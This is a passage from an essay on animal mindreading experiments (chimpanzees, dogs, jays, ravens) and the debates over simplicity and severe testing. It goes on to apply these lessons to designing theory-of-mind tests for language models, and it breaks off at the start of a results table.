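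The simple rule about where agents last saw things can't explain the difference in looking times, because both groups saw the man do the same things. Attention to the barrier or the moving object can't explain it either, because the eye-tracker showed no difference between the groups there. But the statistical evidence is thin. Only one of two measures gave a positive result, and that result (p = 0.033) would just miss the usual threshold after a standard correction for testing two measures. Povinelli, who had helped design the test, did not accept the conclusion and published a critical analysis with a colleague (Henley and Povinelli, *Seeing Through*, 2020).

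### Dogs that remembered the screens

When an animal fails a goggles test, it may have forgotten which barrier was which. Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues (2024), in *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*, checked for this. They built two tunnels, one blue and one yellow, with a transparent screen inside one and an opaque screen inside the other. After the dogs had explored both, an experimenter sat out of sight behind the tunnels and made chopping noises on a board. Of the 32 dogs that went on to the test, 23 went first to the tunnel that would let them see her, so most remembered where the transparent screen was and could use this for themselves.

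The dogs did not use it to predict what she could see. When she looked through a tunnel towards a bucket on the dog's side, the dogs looked first to that side in 60% of trials, and changing the screen in her way from transparent to opaque made no detectable difference. In a second experiment, the researchers forbade another 60 dogs to take food and then gave them the chance to steal it from in front of either tunnel. The dogs hesitated longer if the experimenter had stayed in the room, hidden behind a curtain, than if she had left. But they didn't prefer the food that the opaque screen hid from her.

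The check with the chopping board makes this failure more informative than most, but the failure still doesn't prove that dogs can't project their experience onto others. A dog that stole the "wrong" piece first wasn't penalised and could usually eat the other piece too, so it had little reason to choose carefully. Lonardo and colleagues also note that a person peering through a narrow tunnel may be unlike anything a dog has seen. This problem is hard to avoid because the test depends on an unfamiliar barrier.

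### Jays that re-hide their food

Jays and ravens bury food and come back for it later, and birds that saw them bury it may steal it. In *An avian perspective on simulating other minds*, Emery and Clayton (2016) describe their experiment, published in 2001, in which western scrub-jays hid food in trays, either alone or with another jay watching. The jays got the trays back three hours later, always in private. They moved much of the food they had hidden in front of another bird to new places, but left the food they had hidden in private where it was. Only jays that had stolen from other birds moved their food in this way. Emery and Clayton suggested that these former thieves used their own experience to anticipate what the watching bird would do.

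As in the goggles test, the difference lies in what the subjects have been through. But stealing can teach a jay several things, including that food in these trays tends to disappear, and any of them might change its behaviour. Van der Vaart, Verbrugge and Hemelrijk (2012), in *Corvid Re-Caching without ‘Theory of Mind’*, went further and built a computer simulation that moved its food in the same way without attributing anything to anyone. It works through stress and bad memory:

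1. Being watched is stressful, and a stressed bird hides more food, which includes digging up what it has just hidden and hiding it again.
2. Because it has moved food around, it later remembers hiding food in many places that are now empty.
3. When it searches those places and finds nothing, it becomes stressed again, and so it re-hides the food that it does find.

The simulated birds re-hid more food after being watched, as the real ones had, although they kept no memory of whether anyone had watched. The same model reproduced a second experiment, in which jays re-hid more after a dominant bird had watched than after a subordinate one had, and re-hid a larger share of the food they had buried close to the onlooker. The model therefore avoids Tomasello and Call's complaint that sceptics need a new rule for every result. The researchers chose its three adjustable parameters to fit the jays'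 behaviour, but kept them the same for both experiments. To explain why only former thieves re-hide food, they had to assume that only thieves have learned that experimenters move trays between cages, and so only thieves are worried by a neighbour who can't reach the tray.

The stress model is specific enough to be proved wrong, which is an advantage over a rule made up after the results are known. It predicts that jays should re-hide more food under any stress, even without a social cause, and that removing some of their food should have this effect. Thom and Clayton tested the idea with real thefts and concluded, in the title of their 2013 paper, that *Re-caching by Western Scrub-Jays (Aphelocoma californica) Cannot Be Attributed to Stress*. Even if the stress model is false, it showed that mindreading wasn't needed to explain the 2001 result alone.

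### Ravens and the peephole

In the jay experiment, the birds had seen the onlooker while they were hiding the food, so a sceptic can say that they remembered which way it was facing. Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016), in *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, removed the onlooker. They used two adjoining rooms with windows between them that they could close with wooden covers. Each cover had a two-centimetre peephole that they could also open or close.

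The researchers first recorded how ravens hid food in two conditions. In one, the windows were open and another raven watched from next door. In the other, the windows were covered and another raven could be heard but not seen. The ravens finished hiding the food faster, and returned less often to improve the hiding place, when another raven could watch. Next, each raven learned to use a peephole. A person on the other side showed the raven a piece of cheese and buried it while the raven watched through the hole. The raven then went next door to find it. Ten ravens began the study, but one was afraid of the peepholes and dropped out.

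In the test, the window covers were closed, one peephole was open and the next room was empty. A hidden loudspeaker played the calls and wing-beats of another raven. Each of the nine remaining birds was tested twice. They finished hiding their food faster than they had with the windows covered and the peepholes closed (p = 0.012), and made fewer return visits to improve the hiding places (p = 0.024). They had no gaze to read and had never seen another raven use a peephole, but had only looked through one themselves, in the opposite direction.

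Bugnyar and colleagues also report that the birds' behaviour did not differ significantly from their behaviour when another raven was watching through the window. With nine birds, this is weak evidence that the two situations were the same to them, especially since the difference in speed was close to significant (p = 0.08).

The peephole gave a view of only part of the room, so a raven could have protected its food by hiding it outside that part. On average, the birds hid 2.78 pieces out of view of the open peephole and 1.78 in view, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.297). A raven that worked out what a rival could see from the hole should have hidden more of its food out of view. The birds may have recognised only that someone might be watching.

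Emery and Clayton admire the experiment but think the ravens may have been reacting to the strangeness of hearing a bird they couldn't see. They also point out that a raven might have looked through the peephole and found the room empty. Bugnyar's team had anticipated part of this objection. A generally nervous bird should avoid its hiding places altogether, but the ravens still went back to look at them and cut down only on touching the food. The team also argued that stress should have made the ravens hide more food and return to it more often, but the return visits went down. Playing the same recording with both peepholes closed would have been a more direct control. The birds did hear live ravens with the peepholes closed, but some of the effect may still have come from the recording.

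### Failures to replicate

Most of these bird experiments used fewer than a dozen animals, often from a single colony, and some similar results have since failed to replicate. Legg and Clayton (2014), in *Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius) conceal caches from onlookers*, had found that jays hid a larger share of their food behind an opaque barrier when another jay was watching. *Current desires of conspecific observers affect cache-protection strategies* had reported that jays preferred to hide food the watching bird had just eaten its fill of and so was less likely to steal.

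Amodio, Farrar and colleagues (2021), in *Little evidence that Eurasian jays protect their caches by responding to cues*, set out to test whether jays could combine the two kinds of information. Over five experiments, they found no reliable sign that the birds used either. One experiment repeated Legg and Clayton's procedure exactly. The typical jay put 50% of its food out of view when another bird was watching and 44% when it was alone, a difference well within chance. Across all five experiments, the team tested seven predictions that the jays would protect their food, and in four of them the result was in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

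Clayton was an author of both the original studies and the replication, and many of the birds were the same, so a difference between laboratories is an unlikely explanation. However, the birds were about five years older in the replication and may have changed. The analysis of each new experiment included only seven to nine birds, so a small effect could have been missed. But the original studies were also small, and Amodio and colleagues suggest that those studies may have overestimated the effect. Overestimates are common when researchers run many small studies and publish the ones that work.

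Nobody in this series repeated the experiments with the thieving scrub-jays or the ravens, so neither has been refuted. But the replication should lower our confidence in a striking result from a few birds. Reviews have been slow to reflect this. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* (2025) still presents the 2001 experiment as showing that "it takes a thief to know a thief".

### What the subject learns from the goggles

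Even if a subject passed the goggles test perfectly, it would still be disputable what it had learned from wearing the goggles. Andrews (2005), in *Chimpanzee Theory of Mind*, argues that Povinelli and Vonk's test fails by their own standard. A chimpanzee wearing the opaque blue bucket bumps into things and can't pick up what it wants. It may learn that one *can't do things* in that bucket, without any thought about seeing. Given a choice between two people wearing buckets, it would then beg from the one who can do things, because the other is unlikely to hand over food.

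It would still be generalising from itself to others, but Andrews thinks this needn't involve mental states. If I eat a berry when I'm alone and it makes me sick, I can predict that the same kind of berry will make you sick, without having watched anyone else eat one or thinking about anyone's mind.

Andrews reports that Vonk replied in correspondence that the chimpanzees could move about freely in the opaque bucket, so there is no reason to think they would learn what they can't do. Andrews answers that the chimpanzee then has no reason to avoid the person in the opaque bucket, since it managed perfectly well in one itself. I don't think Andrews's answer quite works. A chimpanzee might already know from other situations that people who can't see it don't respond to begging. It would then only need to learn that the blue bucket stops one from seeing.

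Andrews's version of the objection is also weaker against the later experiments. Karg's chimpanzees and Kano's apes didn't wear anything, and the barriers only blocked their view of what was behind. In the box experiment, the experimenter could pull food out of either box equally well, so the rule "avoid the person who can't do things" wouldn't help a chimpanzee choose which lid to reach under.

Lurz and the psychologist Gergely Csibra, among others, have raised a related objection, that an animal may think of seeing as a physical relation, an unobstructed line between the eyes and an object. The apes could then have learned that the white cloth blocks such lines, just as one learns that a wall does. Kano and colleagues accept that their results would fit an amended rule, on which agents search for things in the last place to which they had a clear line of sight, and "clear" depends on what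 the ape has learned about the barrier.

Andrews's argument is a bigger problem for the raven evidence than for the ape evidence. In training, each raven looked through the peephole, saw someone bury cheese, and then ate it. It could have learned that whoever is behind an open peephole ends up with the food. To protect its own food using that lesson, it has to treat another bird as the thief it once was. That is impressive, but it might be the same kind of step as going from my stomach ache to yours.

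The goggles test can therefore exclude a rule learned by watching others with the goggles. The remaining rules must include a step from the subject's own case to someone else's and treat an unfamiliar barrier as equivalent to familiar ones. Some philosophers would already call this a simple form of mindreading.

### A goggles test for a language model

A goggles test for a language model would need a restriction that the model experiences only in its own play. A blindfold or a closed door wouldn't work, because the training text is full of people who miss things behind closed doors. An arbitrary badge in a text-based game might work. If the experimenters choose its effect at random for each run, the training text can't contain the answer. The instructions mustn't explain the effect, since the model could then apply the explanation without having experienced anything. The model must also have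 no record of another player wearing the badge, whether in the conversation or in notes saved from earlier games.

Suppose a game announces facts to its players, such as the colour of a card. In half of the runs, the model misses every announcement while it wears a blue badge and receives every announcement while it wears a green one. In the other half, the badge colours are swapped. After each round, the model can find out what it missed from a full log.

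In the test, the model wears no badge. An opponent learns that a prize is in the left-hand box and then puts on a blue badge. The prize is then moved to the right-hand box, and the move is announced. The opponent will try to open one of the boxes, and the model earns a point if it locks that box first. If the blue badge blocks announcements, the model should lock the left-hand box. Otherwise, it should lock the right-hand one. The text of the test is the same in every run, so a player that relies only on what it has observed of opponents will make the same choice whatever effect the blue badge had on it earlier.

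The animal experiments suggest several refinements:

- The practice rounds should contain no boxes or prizes. Otherwise the model might go to an out-of-date box itself and learn that players in blue do that, which would be Andrews's poisonous berry again.
- Before the test, the model should choose a badge for a round in which it needs the announcements. If it picks the wrong one, it hasn't learned what the badges do, and its answer in the test tells us nothing about mindreading. This is the equivalent of the chopping board.
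- Only the first choice should count, with no feedback. Experimenters can't erase a chimpanzee's memory and start again, but they can start a language model afresh as often as they like. Over 1,000 fresh runs, a success rate of 56% would be nearly four standard errors above chance.

The test also needs a control for indiscriminate projection. *Mind or Message?* (2026) gave AI agents a transcript and asked what mattered most to one of the parties. Each agent also had a private table showing what would earn it points. When its table matched that party's, the agent named the right priority 66.6% of the time. When the table was reversed, accuracy on the same transcript fell to 51.6%, so the agents were partly projecting their own preferences onto the party.

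A subject that assumes everyone missed what it missed could pass a goggles test, because its own experience happens to be the right guide to the opponent's. Some runs should therefore put the blocking badge on the model and leave the opponent without one. Afterwards, but before the model chooses, the log should tell it where the prize went. A model that makes the same assumption will then lock the wrong box.

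If the model passed, a sceptic could still reply that it could have inferred that the badge blocks news and then applied the familiar rule that people who miss the news look in the old place. Only the first of those steps would be new. A harder version would use a restriction with no everyday counterpart, such as a badge that removes only the second of any two announcements about the same object. The model would have to work out which announcements a particular opponent had received, much as the ravens would have had to work out which part of the room was visible from the peephole.

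Nobody seems to have published a test of this kind on a language model, though the literature is too large to be certain. The nearest experiments used other AI systems and, importantly, trained them with rewards. *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) took its question from the chimpanzee experiments and asked whether agents could learn by trial and error to infer what others perceive. *The SocialAI School* (2023) adapted the food competition, with an apple and a watching rival. Its agent did better than one that couldn't perceive the rival, so it was using the rival's position and gaze direction. But it had been trained on the same task, with rewards for success, so it could have learned the behavioural rule that a goggles test is meant to exclude.

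## Which explanation should be the default

When a mindreading explanation and a behaviour-reading explanation both fit a result, researchers often ask which is simpler. Sceptics say behaviour-reading is, because it leaves out the step of attributing a mental state, while their opponents say mindreading is, because it explains many results with one ability.

### Morgan's canon

The best-known rule for such cases is Morgan's canon. The British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan wrote in 1894 that we must never explain an action by a "higher psychical faculty" if we can explain it by one that stands lower on the psychological scale. Attributing knowledge to a rival presumably stands higher than noticing which way the rival is facing, so the canon seems to favour behaviour-reading.

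Psychologists disagree about what the rule is for. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Morgan's canon*, most now read it as advice to prefer the simplest explanation. But Morgan himself warned that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth", because explanations that look simple often rely on familiar human traits. For example, Morgan's dog lifted a gate latch with its head by accident and eventually learned to open the gate that way, though the simple explanation would be that it understood the latch. Some scholars therefore read the canon as a guard against anthropomorphism, or attributing human traits to animals. This reading has a difficulty too, since Morgan thought researchers could understand animals only by examining their own minds and reasoning by analogy.

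In *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, Clatterbuck and Sober (2025) defend Morgan's argument for the canon, which most philosophers have thought bad. On their reading, Morgan assumed that an animal with a higher faculty must also have the lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. If the lower faculty already produces the behaviour, the higher one brings no advantage, so we should expect the animal to lack it. The argument works only if we have considered everything the higher faculty might be good for. A chimpanzee that could attribute knowledge might gain nothing from it when competing for fruit but gain a great deal when choosing allies. Bennett also thought it may be bad advice to expect the "lower" hypothesis to be right about very young humans, and agreed with the psychologist Andrew Whiten that the same might be true of chimpanzees.

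### Silence and denial

Povinelli and Vonk's argument that mindreading only adds a step to behaviour-reading doesn't need a scale of higher and lower faculties. Andrews (2016), in *Snipping or Editing?*, sets out the two hypotheses as chains, following the philosopher Elliott Sober:

- Behaviour-reading: the dominant's behaviour → the subordinate's beliefs about that behaviour → the subordinate's behaviour.
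- Mindreading: the dominant's behaviour → the subordinate's beliefs about that behaviour → the subordinate's beliefs about the dominant's mind → the subordinate's behaviour.

The first chain is the second with one link cut out. Povinelli and Vonk hold that the extra link adds no explanatory power.

*Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading* (Sober, 2018) distinguishes two ways to treat an unneeded link in an explanation. Let A be the claim that chimpanzees represent behaviour, and B the claim that they also represent minds. Whatever the evidence, A can't be less probable than A and B together. So if there is evidence for A and none for B, it is reasonable to say nothing about B. Sober calls this the razor of silence. Under the razor of denial, we would accept A and reject B. The probability rule doesn't support that, because "A and not B" is also a combination of two claims. For example,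 if we know only that a woman has a dog, we shouldn't assert that she owns a lead, but it would be odd to conclude that she doesn't.

Some sceptics have denied that animals read minds rather than withholding judgement, and that denial needs evidence of its own. Halina, in *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology* (2015), quotes Penn and Povinelli's conclusion that, on the available evidence, non-human animals "only form representations and reason about observable features".

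There are also several kinds of simplicity, and they favour different explanations. Fitzpatrick (2009), in *The Primate Mindreading Controversy*, notes that behaviour-reading requires less sophisticated representations, while mindreading gives a more unified explanation. The primatologist Frans de Waal argues that it is simpler to suppose that humans and chimpanzees inherited one mechanism from a common ancestor than that each species evolved its own. Fitzpatrick sees no general reason to think that simpler theories are more likely to be true. He argues that when an appeal to simplicity is convincing, it is because of specific background knowledge.

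### One variable in place of many rules

Whiten's 1996 chapter, *When does smart behaviour-reading become mind-reading?*, gave supporters of mindreading explanations their own argument from simplicity. Whiten proposed that a mindreader links situations that look quite different through an intervening variable, a single internal state that many cues affect and that in turn affects many responses.

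Suppose a chimpanzee has five cues that a rival hasn't seen some food: there was a barrier, the rival's back was turned, its eyes were closed, it was behind a door, or it was away. Suppose four of the chimpanzee's responses depend on this, such as whether to take the food now and whether to lead the rival somewhere else. With a separate rule for each pairing of cue and response, the chimpanzee needs 5 × 4 = 20 links. If all five cues feed into one state, "the rival hasn't seen it", and all four responses depend on that state, it needs only 5 + 4 = 9. In general, *m* cues and *n* responses need *m* × *n* links without the shared state and *m* + *n* with it.

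How many links the variable saves depends on the number of cues and responses. With one cue and one response, the direct rule needs one link and the variable needs two. With two of each, both need four. With *m* cues and *n* responses, the variable saves links only when (*m* − 1)(*n* − 1) is greater than 1. Both sides can claim economy because the sceptics consider a chain with one cue and one response, where the variable adds a link, while Tomasello and Call consider the whole list of experiments.

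A chimpanzee doesn't necessarily have the shorter list of rules just because that list is convenient for a psychologist. The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Hayley Clatterbuck* (2015) introduces a paper in which Clatterbuck applies the question of simplicity to the animal's own model of others. A model with many adjustable parameters can fit past data closely and still predict new data badly, because it also fits the coincidences. The Akaike information criterion, a standard score that allows for this, in one form takes the logarithm of the probability that the fitted model gives to the past data and subtracts one for each adjustable parameter. By the same reasoning, a chimpanzee with nine links to learn should need less experience than one with twenty, and coincidences should mislead it less often. This would be an advantage of having the intervening variable, but it doesn't show that chimpanzees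 have it. In *Using Causal Models to Think about Mindreading*, Clatterbuck accepts that such considerations don't provide a way to test for intervening variables.

The count does suggest a test. Suppose the chimpanzee discovers a sixth cue, a new kind of screen that blocks the view. With the variable, it needs only one new link to connect the screen to all four responses, whereas with separate rules it has to learn four. Experimenters could therefore teach it about the screen using one response and see whether the other three also change.

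Fitzpatrick thinks the number of rules matters less than where the animal could have learned them. In one control in the 2000 food competition, Hare and colleagues replaced the opaque barrier with a transparent one, and the subordinates no longer preferred the food behind it. Hare's team argued that the animals had had few chances to learn how groupmates behave around transparent objects. An animal that understands seeing could work out that the dominant sees the food, whereas one that relies on patterns in past behaviour would have little experience to draw on.

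This makes the argument depend on a claim about the chimpanzees' past, which is hard to check. Fitzpatrick suggests testing how easily they learn such regularities. He reports one result from *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) conceal visual and auditory information from others* (Melis, Call and Tomasello, 2006), the study with the opaque tunnel and the silent door. In one condition, an arbitrary cue predicted what the human competitor would do but was unrelated to what she could perceive. The chimpanzees did not learn to use it, although doing so would have earned them food. A sceptic then has to explain why they learn some behavioural rules easily and not others.

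### Sober's two-task test

Sober turned the idea of an intervening variable into a prediction. Two responses with a shared hidden cause should occur together more often than two with separate causes, even when the visible situation stays the same. Recording two responses may therefore show whether there is a hidden state between cue and response, which we can't tell from how often one response follows one cue.

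Sober's proposed test gives each chimpanzee Melis and colleagues' two tasks in quick succession. The chimpanzee can take food from a person unnoticed by choosing an opaque tunnel over a clear one in the first task, and a silent tunnel over a noisy one in the second. A behaviour-reader has one rule about lines of sight and another about noise, and using one rule gives it no reason to use the other. A mindreader that has just considered what the person can see is more likely to consider what she can hear.

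Let S be the stimuli, R₁ the choice of the opaque tunnel and R₂ the choice of the silent one. If separate rules produce the two choices, then

P(R₁ and R₂ | S) = P(R₁ | S) × P(R₂ | S).

In other words, once we know the stimuli, we learn nothing more about one choice by knowing the other. Philosophers say the stimuli *screen off* the two choices from each other. If a shared state produces both choices, the left-hand side should be larger than the right.

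The figures below are invented. Each column describes a chimpanzee that does the pair of tasks 160 times and makes the right choice on each task 75% of the time. The first chimpanzee's two choices are independent. In half of the pairs, the second chimpanzee thinks about what the person might notice and gets both tasks right. In the other half, it guesses on both.

| Result (invented figures) | Separate rules | Shared state |
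|---|---|---|
| Both right | 90 | 100 |
| Only the opaque tunnel right | 30 | 20 |
| Only the silent tunnel right | 30 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 20 |

The two chimpanzees look the same on either task alone. The first chooses the silent tunnel 75% of the time whether it has just chosen the opaque tunnel (90 of 120) or the clear one (30 of 40). The second chooses the silent tunnel 83% of the time after choosing the opaque one (100 of 120), but only 50% of the time after choosing the clear one (20 of 40).

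A correlation like this could reflect alertness, since a chimpanzee that is alert for ten minutes may do better at everything. The test needs a third task that requires attention but has nothing to do with being noticed, such as remembering which cup holds a grape. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Ockham's razor* describes similar reasoning about children. At around 18 months, they start sorting objects into categories and asking for the names of everything. Around then, they also start solving hidden-object tasks and saying "gone". The changes within each pair are correlated, but the pairs aren't correlated with each other, so a general improvement in memory or attention is unlikely to explain them.

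The test also works only if the chimpanzee sometimes fails, because a chimpanzee that always succeeds produces no correlation. And a lack of correlation wouldn't prove that the animal reads only behaviour, since it might understand seeing without understanding hearing. Braeuer, Call and Tomasello extended the food competition to sounds and got a negative result, reported in *Chimpanzees do not take into account what others can hear*. Braeuer, Keckeisen and colleagues found the reverse in dogs stealing forbidden food, which hid auditory but not visual information (*Domestic dogs conceal auditory but not visual information from others*).

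Andrews objects that a behaviour-reader might connect the two tasks too. It could have a general category of *detection*, meaning only that something responds to the presence of something else, as litmus paper responds to acid. The chimpanzee may have learned that it gets food when it isn't detected, whether it hid behind a rock or suppressed its food call. It would then choose both the opaque tunnel and the silent one, and its successes on the two tasks would be correlated without any thought about minds. Povinelli and Vonk's description of a behaviour-reader doesn't exclude such a category.

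Fitzpatrick had already doubted that a behavioural concept could do this. It would have to be broad enough to cover all the cases, but not so broad that an animal could hardly have acquired it, and it couldn't be a mental concept under another name. "Detection" may fail the last condition. Andrews reaches a similar view, arguing that a concept that groups behaviour in the right way is a concept of a mental state. Penn and Povinelli also accepted in 2007 that an animal would be mindreading if it treated dissimilar behaviours as alike because the same cognitive state lay behind them.

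On this weaker standard, Sober's test is informative, because any suitable shared state meets it. A stronger standard requires the animal to represent the state *as* mental, and it is hard to see how any test of behaviour could show that. For an AI system playing games, the weaker standard covers much of what people want to know, because a player with one state for what its opponent has noticed should cope with a new cue or a new kind of move, while a player with separate rules may not.

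### Halina's severe tests

Halina thinks sceptics give too much weight to whether an explanation fits the results. Following the philosopher Deborah Mayo, she argues that a result supports a hypothesis only if the test would probably have shown the hypothesis to be false if it were. She calls such a test severe. Suppose a runner weighs 50 kg before and after a marathon, on a scale that registers only changes of a kilogram or more. The readings are good evidence that the runner didn't lose five kilograms. They also fit the claim that the runner didn't lose more than half a kilogram, but they are no evidence for it, because the scale could have shown 50 kg even if that claim were false.

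Halina argues that, by this standard, the chimpanzee experiments support mindreading rather than behaviour-reading. The mindreading hypothesis predicted the preference for the opaque tunnel and many other results, and any of the experiments could have gone against it. Sceptics, by contrast, count failures as support for their view and write a new rule to fit each success. Halina, borrowing from Mayo, compares this to firing at a board and then drawing the target around the holes.

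Sceptics can still raise a serious doubt, but they need independent evidence for the rival explanation. Early critics of the food competition suggested that the dominant had simply scared the subordinate away from the food it approached. They had such evidence, because researchers already knew how subordinates react to dominants. Heyes suggested that a barrier might have kept ravens from being reminded of a hiding place. Halina does not count this as a serious doubt, because Heyes cited no study showing that barriers have this effect on ravens.

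Lurz replied that the 2000 food competition tests his hypothesis, that chimpanzees track lines of gaze, just as severely as it tests mindreading. If the subordinates had used neither seeing nor lines of gaze, they might well have shown no preference for the hidden food, and both hypotheses would have failed. Both would pass if the subordinates used lines of gaze. His hypothesis was also plausible without the experiment, since other studies show that chimpanzees follow the gaze of others and use it to find food.

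This objection limits what Halina can claim. She puts the severity of a typical experiment above 95%, because researchers accept a difference only if chance would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. But that figure applies only to whether the opaque tunnel makes any difference. If the chimpanzees were following a line-of-gaze rule, the experiment would almost never have shown that the mindreading hypothesis was false.

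The philosopher Irina Mikhalevich also raised the difficulty that sceptics treat behaviour-reading as the default, so they don't think it has to pass any test. Halina's answer, which seems right, is that behaviour-reading is a positive claim about what goes on in an animal's head and needs evidence like any other. A test can then be severe with respect to one rival explanation and useless with respect to another, so researchers have to decide which rivals are realistic for the subject they are testing.

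### What is simple for a language model

Many of these arguments change for language models. De Waal's appeal to common ancestry doesn't apply, because models share no ancestor with humans. But they do learn from human writing, which might give them human abilities or just human-sounding answers. Morgan's evolutionary argument doesn't transfer easily either. A network trained to predict text might learn to represent beliefs because this helps it predict novels, and still have the ability in a simple game that doesn't require it.

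A large language model can also learn separate rules much more easily than a chimpanzee can. Linking each of a thousand cues to each of a thousand responses would take a million links, more than any chimpanzee could learn from its own encounters. But a large language model has many billions of adjustable parameters, and people have written down many of the pairings. Reducing the number of links with Whiten's variable therefore matters less. The variable would still help with new cues, so training on varied text might favour it anyway. We can't tell from the number of links whether the model has learned the variable or separate rules.

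A model may have learned both a general method and a set of memorised answers. Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, describe experiments on networks that learned to add as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. Even after a network had developed a general method, the answers it had memorised earlier kept interfering with its performance on new sums until further training removed them.

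A sceptic can easily meet Halina's demand for independent evidence here. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* (2026), lists known ways for a model to pass a test without the ability being tested. The test may have been in its training data, or the model may piece together an answer from similar questions or exploit an accidental pattern in the test. These are realistic alternative explanations for almost any language-model result.

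Sober's test also needs rethinking. Researchers often compare many models on many tasks, and combining the results can produce a correlation that doesn't exist within any single model. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a weak model passes each of two tasks 50% of the time and a strong model passes each 90% of the time, with independent results within each model. Mixing 100 pairs of results from the weak model with 100 from the strong one creates a correlation between the tasks. The models pass the second task in 106 of the 140 pairs in which they passed the first (76%), but in only 34 of the 60 in which they failed it (57%).

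Running one model many times doesn't solve the problem. If each task has its own fresh conversation, no temporary state can carry over between them, so for fixed prompts the results will be independent whatever mechanism the model uses. If both tasks are in the same conversation, the model's first answer becomes part of the prompt for the second task, so that prompt is no longer fixed.

The test with a sixth cue is more promising. Researchers could use one kind of move to teach a model that an arbitrary signal keeps information from its opponent, then see whether its other kinds of move change too. As with the badges in the goggles test, the model can't have learned the links between the signal and those other moves from its training text.

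### Mistakes in the other direction

Defaulting to the least impressive explanation of a language model's behaviour risks underestimating the model, as researchers have underestimated animals by relying on bad tests. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, give the example of dogs and hidden objects. Experimenters put a reward in a container, moved the container out of the dog's sight, left the reward in the new place and showed the dog the empty container. Dogs did badly, and researchers concluded that they couldn't keep track of a hidden object. Later work found that the dogs were following the container instead of the reward, and other tasks now suggest that they can keep track of hidden objects.

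Language models can also fail a task for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. They read text in chunks called tokens, and a common number such as 100 may be a single token. This causes trouble with sums such as 100,100,100 + 999,999. Voudouris and colleagues report that splitting the digits into tokens from right to left can greatly improve the answers. A model that plays badly when the payoffs are large numbers may therefore be struggling with arithmetic rather than with predicting its opponent.

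Millière and Rathkopf call the assumption that a model's failure always shows a lack of the ability tested *auxiliary oversight*. In one of their examples, researchers can test a model's grammar by asking it whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is better English, or by comparing the probabilities it gives to the two sentences. Comparing probabilities often gives better results, because asking also requires the model to make explicit judgements about grammar.

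Unequal conditions can mislead in the same way. In one comparison, people did better than models on sentences with several nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When a later researcher gave the models a few examples, the models did as well as people or better. A comparison based on a game could have the same problem if people get practice rounds and models don't.

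A model can also fail a problem in non-thinking mode, where it must give its action at once, but solve it in thinking mode, where it can write out its reasoning first. Failure in non-thinking mode is therefore poor evidence about what the model can do in thinking mode.

Millière and Rathkopf also warn against *mechanistic chauvinism*, which means dismissing a model's success because it doesn't work the way a human would. A system with a general method for addition is competent at it even if no human adds that way, whereas a system that has only memorised a table of sums isn't, because it can't do sums outside the table. By the same reasoning, a model that reliably tracks what each player knows would deserve credit for it, however strange its method.

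The classic case of giving too much credit is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic, read a clock and identify composers, tapping out his answers with a hoof. He could do this even when his trainer was away, which ruled out cheating by the trainer, and a 1904 inquiry judged his abilities genuine. By 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had found that Hans failed if the questioner didn't know the answer, or if Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans stopped tapping when he saw slight changes in the questioner's expression. Questioners made these changes unintentionally, and Pfungst couldn't suppress his own even when he tried.

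In a test for a language model, any surface cue could play the role of the questioner's face. A surface cue is a visible feature of the task that lets the model respond correctly without having the ability being tested. For example, the experimenters might describe deceived opponents at greater length than informed ones.

Mitchell offers six principles for avoiding both kinds of mistake:

1. Be aware of your own tendency to see human traits in other things.
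2. Doubt other people's hypotheses and your own, and run controls for other ways of producing the behaviour.
3. Vary the test to see whether the ability holds up.
4. Investigate how the system produces its answers.
5. Distinguish between lacking an ability and being unable to show it.
6. Study the errors, and take negative results seriously.

Her example of the second principle is a dispute about infants. A 2007 study found that they reached for a puppet that had pushed a climber up a hill rather than one that had pushed it down. In 2012 another group noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill, but only in the helping scenes. In their experiments, infants preferred whichever puppet appeared in the scenes with bouncing, and had no preference when the climber bounced in both. The original study's first author replied in 2015 that the new version might have made it harder to see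 what the climber was trying to do. In 2024 a much larger replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell says this kind of exchange is unfortunately rare in AI research.

Her own group's work shows how a score alone can make a model's reasoning look better or worse than it is. The group gave OpenAI's o3 and two other reasoning models puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid, and also asked them to state the rule in words. When the models produced the right grid, they stated a correct, intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Some of their other rules relied on the numbers that stood for the colours, though those numbers were supposed to be irrelevant. When the models received the puzzles as images, they sometimes stated the right rule but produced the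 wrong grid because they had misjudged its size. Experimenters using games can similarly ask the player to forecast the opponent's move as well as recording the player's own, since a model may choose well despite a wrong forecast or badly despite a correct one.

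## The functional view, and whether winning requires tracking beliefs

A player can forecast its opponent correctly and still choose badly, and some researchers think the choice is what matters. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that most tests of theory of mind in language models are "broken" because they only measure whether the model can predict what others will do or think. Riemer and colleagues call this ability literal theory of mind. They want to measure functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's play rationally to a particular partner. They found that language models may not act on a correct prediction about a partner, whereas psychologists can usually assume that the people they test will.

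### Predicting a partner without exploiting it

Riemer and colleagues measure functional theory of mind by regret, the payoff from the best possible play against a given partner minus the player's actual payoff. Their first test was rock-paper-scissors against a partner that plays the same move for 100 rounds. A win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. A player that notices the habit and keeps playing the winning move has a regret close to 0 per round. A player that picks at random averages 0 points per round instead of a possible 1, so its regret is 1.

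Several open models picked the three moves about equally often, even though they could predict the partner's next move almost perfectly. Riemer and colleagues also calculated the regret each model would have had if it had always played the best response to its own predictions. For comparison, they ran a simple learning program that records how well each move has worked. The last row of the table comes from a later test of a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers.

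| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round if it had followed its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
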